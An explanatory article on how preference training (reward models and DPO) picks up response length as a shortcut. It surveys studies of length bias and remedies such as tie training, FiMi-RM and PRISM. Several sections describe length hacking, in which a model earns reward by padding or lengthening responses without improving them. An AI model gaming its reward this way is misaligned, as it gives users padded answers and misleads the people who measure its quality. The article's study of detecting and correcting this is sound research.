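# Response length as a shortcut in preference training: length bias, data ordered by length, and model collapse

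## How preference training works and where response length enters

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text and adjusts it using pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one response better. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard way to adapt a pretrained model towards the responses people prefer. A known weakness is that better responses also tend to be longer, so a model can satisfy the training objective partly by changing how much it writes.

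### What a learner can infer from one comparison

A rater compares two responses to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" One reads, "Mostly because its starch slowly crystallises and hardens, even in a sealed bag. This happens fastest in the fridge, so freeze bread you want to keep." The other reads, "Because it dries out in the air." The rater picks the answer about starch. The prompt and the two responses form a preference pair, in which the starch answer is the chosen response and the drying answer is the rejected one.

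The chosen response names the right cause, gives advice, mentions a fridge, is two sentences long and has 26 words to the other's 7. The pair records which response the rater chose but not why, so any of these features could equally well explain the choice. More pairs will rule out some explanations, such as the fridge, since few good answers mention one, but they may not rule out length. If the chosen response is the longer one in 65 of every 100 pairs, a rule that only counts words will get those 65 right.

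A feature like this, which predicts the training label but is not what the label is meant to measure, is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a small example, in which a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing once location no longer matched the category. It had learned where the shapes were, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that people cared about the outline instead. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal marker on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

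New test examples from the same source will not expose a shortcut, because the feature still predicts the label there. The test has to break that link, which for length means using pairs of equal length or pairs whose longer response is worse. Length is a harder case than the corner of a picture because a star's position has nothing to do with its being a star, while the extra words in the bread answer contain the explanation. Some preference for longer responses is therefore justified, and length bias is only the part beyond what quality warrants.

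### The probability of a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token:

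$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $T$ is the number of tokens in $y$, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities.

No token's log-probability can be positive, because no probability exceeds one, so adding tokens to a response can never raise its total log-probability and usually lowers it. If a model gives each token a probability of one half, a response of 10 tokens has a log-probability of about −6.9 and one of 20 tokens about −13.9. Most preference methods do not use this raw score, however, and when they compare two models, each token's term can be positive or negative.

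### Reward models and reinforcement learning

To learn from verdicts, a method needs some assumption about how quality produces them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a single score $r$ and makes the probability of a verdict depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

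The subscripts $w$ and $l$ (for winning and losing) mark the chosen and the rejected response. The probability is 0.5 when their scores are equal, about 0.73 when the chosen response scores 1 higher, and about 0.95 when it scores 3 higher. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that the model also assumes consistent rankings, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. People break this rule when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A rater might choose one answer for its accuracy and the next for its thoroughness, and a single score has to reflect both judgments. If length influenced some of the judgments, its effect is mixed into the same score.

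A reward model is a network that computes this score. Developers train it on preference pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the data, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Then comes reinforcement learning: the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the language model near where it began. The quantity to maximise, on average over the responses the model writes, is

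$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The logarithm is the log-ratio of the response. It is zero if both models find the response equally probable and positive if training has made it more probable. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger value holds the model closer to its start.

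### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from a reward model takes several stages and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains on the preference pairs directly. In the paper's experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning.

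The derivation starts from a known fact about the objective above, which is that its best possible solution has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up the responses with high scores. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the result add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can do. But one can solve the formula for the score, which gives

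$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels. With the model in training in place of the ideal one, what remains of the score is called the implicit reward of a response:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

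The DPO loss has the same form as the loss of a reward model, with the implicit reward as the score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is an average over the $|\mathcal{D}|$ preference pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The language model's own log-ratios serve as the scores, so no separate reward model is needed. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the chosen response's implicit reward and the rejected one's.

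The loss doesn't require the chosen response to become more probable. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a software library for this kind of training, notes that the gap between the two responses typically widens because the rejected response becomes less probable. Often both responses become less probable, and Li and colleagues treat that as routine and not in itself a fault.

Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so is its implicit reward:

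$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If each word in the bread example counts as one token, the length gap (tokens in the chosen response minus tokens in the rejected one) is 19. Before training, the two models are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss on the pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and an update raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.1. The chosen response's implicit reward rises to 0.26 and the rejected one's to 0.07, and the loss drops to about 0.60, even though the model has not learned to tell a good answer from a bad one. An update that lowered every token's log-probability by 0.1 would raise the loss to about 0.79. If the loss averaged the log-ratios over tokens instead of summing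 them, either update would leave it at 0.69.

This arithmetic covers a single pair, and only experiments can show whether real training drifts this way. Hugging Face's library nonetheless uses the sum by default. A separate setting divides the sum by the number of tokens, which the documentation presents as a remedy for length bias.

### Batches, epochs and shuffling

A loss defines what training should reduce. Gradient descent reduces it by repeatedly computing how the loss changes with each parameter (the gradient) and moving every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

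Calculating the gradient over the whole dataset for every step would take too much computation, so each update uses a small batch as a sample of the full set. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a well-known image classifier that took 450,000 updates on batches of 256 pictures. The same number of updates on the full set of 1.28 million would have needed 5,000 times the computation. If the examples are drawn uniformly at random, the batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full one, meaning that individual updates are noisy but not consistently wrong in any direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, from the same book, shows this for a draw of one example.

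In practice, training runs go through the data in epochs, each a single pass over the whole set. Raschka's *sgd methods* describes the usual procedure of shuffling the data at the start of every epoch and then using each example once. Li and colleagues trained on 5,383 ranked lists of responses in batches of 32, so three epochs came to 504 updates.

Suppose someone sorted those lists by length instead of shuffling them. The first batch would hold the 32 shortest and the last batches only long ones. Every example would still be used, and if all the gradients were computed from the same parameters, the order would not affect their sum. But each update starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so an early run of short examples changes the model that is later trained on the long ones. Many runs also change the learning rate during training, in which case one end of the sorted data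 gets larger steps than the other. We might therefore suspect that length-ordered training (showing the examples in order of response length) could produce a different model from shuffled training, but this inference from how the updates work does not establish how large the difference is or whether the result would be worse.

### Four ways in for length

Length bias can enter preference training at the first step, when raters label which response is better. A rater may choose the longer response because it looks thorough, even when its content is not better, and all later training relies on that label. Selecting pairs by length, or labelling them by length, deliberately introduces the same bias.

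In reinforcement learning, length bias can also enter through the reward model. This model has to predict how raters would judge responses they haven't seen, and it may rely on token count more than the raters did. The language model is then trained directly on the reward model's scores. Raheja and Pochhi attribute length hacking, in which a model earns reward by writing more, to a biased reward model combined with too weak a constraint keeping the language model close to the reference model. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it avoids this source of bias, but it can still learn length bias from the preference labels.

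The loss can introduce a length bias even when the labels are correct, because a score summed over tokens has more terms for a longer response. The order or composition of batches can also introduce one when both the labels and the loss are sound, because a batch of only short or only long responses is not a representative sample of the data. Fixing one of these sources does little to fix the others. A model trained with a loss that averages over tokens can still learn a length bias from the raters' labels, and careful labeling does not affect how a training script sorts its files.

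### Two uses of "model collapse"

"Model collapse" most often refers to the decay of models over generations, each trained on text that its predecessor wrote, and this is unrelated to preference pairs. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used the term this way in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare material disappears first, and later the output bears little resemblance to the original data. In their experiments with a small language model, keeping a random 10% of the original data in each generation limited the damage to a minor loss. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still defines the term by this recursive training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of them conflicting. They argue that several of the best-known predicted outcomes are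 easy to avoid, and that many of these predictions unrealistically assume developers discard all earlier data after each generation.

In preference training, collapse means a breakdown within a single training run rather than across generations of models, and the word again covers more than one kind of failure. Raheja and Pochhi use "preference collapse" for a loss of variety. Without a term that keeps the model close to the reference model, the theoretical optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring response. Li and colleagues use "generation collapse" for a model losing the ability to write coherent text. They trained Llama-2-7B, an openly available model, to rank lists of four responses about driving, using a loss that averages over tokens. On 600 unseen lists, the model ranked the right response first 99.5% of the time, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token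 "textt" in almost every sample. Fourteen of the 17 base models they tried broke down in this or a similar way. The researchers had ranked the driving responses by the severity of the physical consequences, not by length, so the result is evidence that a model can rank responses well and still produce unusable text, but not that length causes the failure.

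## When a preference for longer responses is a bias

A longer response can score well because it contains more information, because raters prefer length itself, or because the reward model gives too much weight to token count, which a network can detect far more easily than it can check a fact. We can separate the justified part of this preference from the bias by examining individual responses, but not by averaging over many pairs.

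### Padding, one-line answers and requests for detail

Suppose the good answer about stale bread from the earlier example is padded with an opening that praises the question, a remark that people eat bread all over the world, and closing sentences that repeat the first ones. This makes it three times as long and no more useful. A rater who prefers the padded version to the original favours length itself. If raters rate the two versions equally but the reward model scores the padded one higher, the model has overweighted length.

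Some questions need only a one-line answer. If a prompt asks for the chemical symbol of potassium, "K" is a complete response. A response that gives "P" and adds a paragraph about phosphorus is longer but wrong, and a reward model that scores it higher is favouring length over correctness. Real pairs are rarely this clear. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) give an example from a model that they trained with reinforcement learning. The question asks which of four mixtures a magnet will separate. Before this training, the model wrongly chose the paper and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly chose the iron and aluminium nails and added more than a hundred words of explanation, some of it bad physics. The second response deserves to win because it is correct, but it is also longer, so a reward model can't learn from this pair alone which difference matters.

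When a beginner asks for a detailed explanation of how to bake sourdough, forty words are not enough, so a rater who prefers a six-hundred-word answer is not showing bias. Because the right length depends on the prompt, a reward model that subtracted points for every token would go wrong here, just as a length-biased one goes wrong on the potassium prompt.

### Length in the labels

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared chosen and rejected responses in four preference datasets. In one, which records the votes of people chatting with pairs of models, the chosen responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In two datasets rated by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239 words in the first and 198 and 175 in the second. The gap was smaller in the second, where GPT-4 graded helpfulness, truthfulness and other qualities separately and the average grade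 decided the label. The researchers suggest that this may have weakened GPT-4's biases. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of people and GPT-4 as raters. They also don't measure how much of the extra length was useful.

Reward models can also favour shorter responses. Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgments of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, and its scores fell slightly with length (a correlation of about −0.3). They point out that a short response, such as a refusal, is often the harmless one. A reward model's preference for length therefore depends on what raters were judging, and the finding that longer responses score higher applies mostly to data about helpfulness.

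### Rewards at matched lengths

In their main experiments, Singhal and colleagues used three helpfulness datasets and models with 7 billion parameters. WebGPT contains people's judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes is the chosen response. RLCD contains dialogues in which a model wrote both responses, one of them after an instruction such as "be unhelpful".

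The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and then used it for reinforcement learning. Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The table shows their main measurements.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
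| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at matched length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The correlations come from sets of eight responses to the same prompt, so they don't merely reflect that some questions need longer answers. They are high even though the labels favor longer responses only slightly. This is possible because a correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how steeply. Suppose a reward model learned nothing from the WebGPT pairs except which response was longer. Its best estimate would be a probability of 0.557 that the longer response is preferred, a gap of about 0.23 in score, but it would still score the longer response higher in every pair. Reinforcement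 learning makes the highest-scoring responses more probable, so a slight preference for length in the labels can become a strong one in what the language model writes.

To see how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after reinforcement learning within each bucket. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets, so nearly the whole gain came from moving to longer responses. However, the new responses on WebGPT and Stack were so much longer that they hardly overlapped in length with the old ones. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model. This time, the share of the gain that remained within buckets was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack was the exception in both comparisons.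 Its responses were already close to the token limit, which left little room to grow, and technical questions may also let a reward model rely on more than length.

### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores what a response says:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the response has exactly $L$ tokens, where $L$ is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, a response of 78 tokens gets a reward of 0.5 whether it is correct or nonsense.

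The resulting model won 56% of comparisons with the starting model on WebGPT, while the model trained with the learned reward won 58%. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The starting model would get 50% against itself. A panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models judged responses to 500 prompts per dataset. With 500 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by a couple of points, so the important result is that the two rewards led to similar win rates, and their order means little.

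Two further runs suggest that the annotators weren't simply rewarding length. Taking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave 141 tokens on WebGPT and a win rate of 48%, while the model trained on the formula won 56% with only 118 tokens, so training must have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the cause is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Repetitive filler would move the model far from its start, so adding description may be the way to reach the target length with the least penalty. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD even though the responses were longer, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

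The experiment is good evidence that the language model learned little from these reward models that it could not have learned from a token counter. It is weaker evidence about quality because, as the researchers acknowledge, the simulated annotators may have a length bias too. It also doesn't settle whether later reward models, trained on better data, would do better than the formula.

### Exceptions learned by rote

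The more recent *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) suggests how a reward model can fit its training data well and still rely on length with new prompts. The researchers trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times, each time on a different part of a dataset. Every preference pair was in the training data of 20 runs and missing from the other five, so they could compare how well the model judged a pair with and without having trained on it. If the chosen response gets a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.3 otherwise, the difference of 0.6 measures how far the model memorised that pair instead of applying what it had learned from other pairs.

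They did this for two datasets of human preferences, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs, and labelled each response with 84 features, including length, politeness and refusals. A small network then predicted the memorisation scores from the differences in features between chosen and rejected responses. The reward model tended to get a pair right without having seen it when the chosen response was longer or more complex, but only by memorising it when the chosen response was simpler. In the smaller dataset, the most heavily memorised pairs typically had brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. These are the potassium cases, which the model had learned as exceptions to a rule that longer is better.

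The reward models learned shortcuts other than length. They learned to recognise which language model had written a response, and they generalised easily to responses that comply with a request but had to memorise refusals. Repeating the experiment with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. However, the method finds only associations, so it does not establish that length itself caused the scores. Its estimates are also noisy, because each pair was left out of only five runs.

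Singhal and colleagues had seen a related pattern three years earlier. On most training pairs, their reward models' scores for the two responses stayed close together. On the few pairs where the scores were far apart, the longer response usually scored higher, including when that was wrong. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have shaped how the models scored the rest.

A small set of preference pairs can be enough to bias a reward model, though the evidence is clearer for formatting than for length. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with a list or bold text from a set of preference pairs, then added a few pairs in which the two responses differed only in whether they used that formatting. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of the same kind, where an unbiased model should pick the formatted version half the time. Without any added data, the reward model picked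 the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

The added pairs were unusually effective examples because only the formatting could explain the label. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so a model learns less from each one about any single feature. We can't tell from this how many padded responses would create a length bias, but it suggests that assuming a few careless labels will have little effect in a large dataset is risky.

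### Why more data may not remove the bias

One might hope that a learner with enough pairs would eventually work out that quality matters and length does not. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that in general it won't. They study a simplified form of DPO in which the score of a response is a weighted sum of its features. Some features determine its real value and others, which they call spurious, only tend to accompany it. For small score differences, training settles where

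$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all pairs, and $\tilde\theta$ is how far training has moved each weight. The number of pairs does not appear in the equation. More data from the same source improve the estimates of the averages $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but if those averages put weight on length, adding data does not remove it.

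This can happen even when raters ignore length. Suppose responses have only two features, quality and length, in arbitrary units. The better response leads by 1 unit of quality in half of the pairs and by 3 in the other half. Within each half, it is 2 units longer in half of the pairs and the same length as the other response in the rest. Raters choose the better response 60% of the time in every kind of pair. Solving the equation gives length half as much weight per unit as quality. A 60% chance corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4 in every pair, but a weight on quality alone would make the gap three times as large for a lead of 3 as for a lead of 1. Putting some weight on length brings the gaps in the four kinds of pair closer to 0.4 overall. As a result, a response half a unit worse but 2 units longer gets the higher score.

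In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) summarize the result by saying that these methods make AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in training. The theorem is slightly weaker because it shows only that spurious features "generically" receive weight, which allows exceptions. An important exception occurs when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and judge by quality alone. Such raters would be surer of their verdict when one response leads by 3 in quality than when it leads by 1. A weight on quality would reproduce their choices, and with unlimited data the weight on length would vanish. Real raters are unlikely to be so regular. Raheja and Pochhi point out that people judge by different attributes in different comparisons, which is one reason to expect some weight on length to remain.

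Giving weight to length also does no harm as long as the relation between length and quality stays the same. It starts to do harm when that relation changes, for example because a language model has learned to pad its responses.

The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and to label one response at random as the chosen one. No weight on length can predict a coin flip, so these pairs pull that weight towards zero. They leave the weight on quality alone because quality doesn't differ within them. If in the example above one pair in four is a tie with a length difference of 2 units, the weight on length falls by more than half, to about a fifth of the weight on quality. The better response then wins the comparison it had lost. In the simplest case, Moya and colleagues show that the spurious weight shrinks to at most

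$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its former size, where $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda_0$ is the average squared difference in the spurious feature among them, and $\sigma^2$ is the same quantity among the ties. Ties with large differences in length therefore do more than ties with small ones.

The researchers tested this on a language model that had to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as building age, lobby size and number of employees, correlated with quality in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time when that correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. With ties (pairs of equally good hotels) in the training data, the figures were 92%, 83% and 87%. The same amount of extra data,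 made up of ties that differed less in the irrelevant details, gave only 77% in the reversed case, so the gain did not come from quantity alone.

The hotel test is synthetic and does not involve length. For length, a developer would have to find or write equally good responses of different lengths, and Moya and colleagues call constructing ties at scale an open problem. According to their analysis, near-ties are good enough, which makes the task easier. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), selects the ties with the most influence on spurious reliance from a fixed pool, for developers who can train on only a limited number.

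### Correcting the reward model

The most direct correction is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every token. Singhal and colleagues tried this during reinforcement learning. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise at all. On RLCD, training worked and responses averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but the simulated annotators preferred them to the ordinary model's responses only 44% of the time. The developer also has to guess the right penalty per token, whereas later methods are designed to learn how much length contributes to the score.

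*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ODIN as a comparison. ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. Training pushes the length head to follow response length and the quality head to be uncorrelated with it, while the two together still have to predict the raters' choices. The length head accounts for whatever part of those choices token count can explain, so the quality head can serve as the reward by itself.

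Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained reward model's scores without retraining it. For each response, it fits a line through the scores of other responses of similar length and treats the line's value at that response's length as the part of the score due to length. Suppose responses of around 200 tokens typically score 1.5 and those of around 100 tokens score 1.0. A 200-token response with a score of 1.7 is then 0.2 above what its length predicts, and a 100-token response with a score of 1.4 is 0.4 above, so the shorter one now ranks first. However, the method treats any real advantage that long responses have on average as bias.

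Zhao and colleagues object that ODIN and similar methods assume a straight-line relation between length and reward. Their own method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model that has the length bias. A second, small network learns to predict the reward from a response's token count alone, and its prediction can follow any curve. The reward model then trains further to predict the raters' choices and to make its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The two networks train in turns of eight steps each, so that the curve keeps up with the bias as it changes. The fitted curves rose steeply for short responses, flattened for longer ones and in some cases bent slightly downwards for the longest. A straight-line correction would therefore be too small for short responses and too large for long ones.

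The researchers tested the method on 7- and 9-billion-parameter models with dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The corrected reward model was less accurate than an ordinary one on pairs whose chosen response was longer, more accurate on pairs whose rejected response was longer, and slightly less accurate overall. They also used the corrected model to pick the best of eight responses and to relabel pairs for DPO. They report less verbose output and a better length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if response lengths were equal.

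Length is only one shortcut, and a model that can no longer use it may turn to another. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, therefore treat several at once. Their method, PRISM, which shares only its name with a dataset of human preferences, changes the reward model's loss to

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

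with the first term averaged over pairs. $K$ measures how similar the two responses are in features such as length, variety of vocabulary and flattery, and $\rho_j$ is the correlation between reward and feature $j$ within a batch. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two changes. Since $K$ is largest when the responses match, the first change demands a wider score gap exactly where length can't help. It is a gentle push, because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. For a pair with equal scores, it strengthens the pair's pull on the model by about 5% at most. The second change penalises any tendency of the reward to rise or fall with a listed feature.

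On RM-Bench, a test of reward models that includes misleading differences in style, reward correlated strongly with length for an ordinary reward model and hardly at all for PRISM. PRISM also had the highest average accuracy, 71.0% against 70.1% for the next best model. It did worse at the hardest level, which pairs a correct response in a plain style with a wrong one in a more elaborate style. There it chose the correct response 46.9% of the time, below both the 50% expected from guessing and the best competitor's 53.0%. A reward model's scores can be uncorrelated with length and still favour the worse response. A correlation near zero can also occur when reward and length have a curved relation, like the one Zhao and colleagues found.

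PRISM needs a list of features to watch. *DynaCF* (2026) criticizes existing corrections more generally because many depend on fixed rules or on shortcuts identified in advance. Tie training has less of this problem because a varied set of ties will differ in features that nobody thought to list.

Response-conditioned training changes the prompt but not the response. A developer adds a length instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, to the prompt of an existing response. If the response breaks the instruction, the reward model must score it lower with the new prompt than with the original, and if the response follows the instruction, the model must score it higher. The response is identical in both cases, so the model can't rely on token count alone and has to relate length to what the prompt asked for.

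### Whether the corrections remove too much

All of these methods face the objection that length carries real information. If longer responses are better on average because they contain more, a reward model forced to ignore length will lose some of its ability to recognise good ones. An experiment by Singhal and colleagues appears to support this. They discarded preference pairs until the chosen response was shorter as often as it was longer, and by similar amounts. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% and from 70% to 61.9% respectively. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1% and the correlation barely changed.

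Lower accuracy is hard to interpret, however, because the test labels come from the same raters as the training labels. If the raters preferred longer responses, a reward model without that preference should agree with them less. Zhao and colleagues defend the small loss of accuracy in their own results this way. In their test data, the chosen response was the longer one in 58% of pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer response would be right 58% of the time. Part of the drop in accuracy on Stack must be harmless, for this reason or another. When Singhal and colleagues used the balanced reward model for reinforcement learning there, the language model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and still beat the ordinary version in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the balanced version won only 44%.

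Reducing the correlation with length also doesn't have to lower accuracy. In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues added pairs that ranked a rejected response to the right question above a good response to a different question. The correlation dropped from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, while accuracy held steady or improved slightly. Although these pairs don't target length directly, they train the reward model to check whether a response addresses its prompt, so length explains less of its scores.

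The objection is stronger against methods that enforce independence from a feature regardless of the prompt. Ye and colleagues include a helpfulness score among the shortcut features they extract, though helpfulness is surely part of what a reward model should measure. Length is a milder case of the same problem. Moya and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that can change without altering human preferences if the features that matter stay fixed. Padding meets that definition, but the extra steps in a sourdough recipe don't, and counting tokens isn't enough to distinguish them.

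Some methods make the length correction depend on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues describe ALBM, which adds a component that analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward, so a request for detail can be treated differently from a request for a chemical symbol. Response-conditioned training is meant to give the same flexibility through explicit length instructions. Most prompts contain no such instruction, though, so someone or something must decide how long each response should be. If that decision comes from the same raters or preference data, the bias toward longer responses can return.

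## How DPO turns length differences into longer responses

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the methods above don't carry over to it directly. It also lengthens responses by more than its training data would suggest. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, using two datasets of human preferences. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dataset of dialogues with an assistant, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the dataset of Reddit post summaries. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on each dataset and sampled 256 responses per model. These were about twice as long on average as the responses in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from the reference model, led to longer responses.

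Later experiments found smaller increases. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO lengthened the responses of six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters by 8% to 41% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, found that one model's responses grew from 262 to 372 tokens on the same benchmark, but those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct barely changed, going from 421 to 422. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same dataset, UltraFeedback, and its responses grew from 326 to 393 tokens. The amount of lengthening must therefore depend partly on details of training or sampling, not only on the data and the loss.

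### Outputs unlike the training data

In one of Park and colleagues' runs on the dialogue data, responses became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. Further training only made the responses longer and moved the model further from the reference model. The researchers suspect that the model quickly learned to write more, which GPT-4 tends to reward, but did not learn subtler features of good responses.

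Moving away from the reference model does not by itself explain the extra length. When the researchers added a length penalty to the loss, models with a small $\beta$ moved further from the reference model than ordinary models with $\beta = 0.5$, but wrote responses of about the same length.

Park and colleagues instead trace the excess length to outputs unlike the training data. They calculated the implicit reward of the responses in the dataset and found little or no correlation with length. For the trained models' own responses, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. On this account, DPO learns a reward that works on responses like those in its training data but favours longer responses elsewhere. The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning when a reward model scores responses unlike those it was trained on.

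The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the implicit reward is calculated from the trained model's own probabilities. When the model writes, it tends to pick tokens that training has made more probable, so the log-ratio, averaged over the tokens it might write at a given position, can't be negative. A response of 300 tokens will therefore tend to get a higher implicit reward than one of 100, whatever the model learned. A model trained only to prefer British spelling would still tend to give its longer responses higher implicit rewards, because they contain more places where it could differ from the reference model. Responses from the dataset don't have this tendency, since the trained model didn't write them. The pattern Park and colleagues found could therefore come from adding up log-ratios over more tokens, without any learned preference for length.

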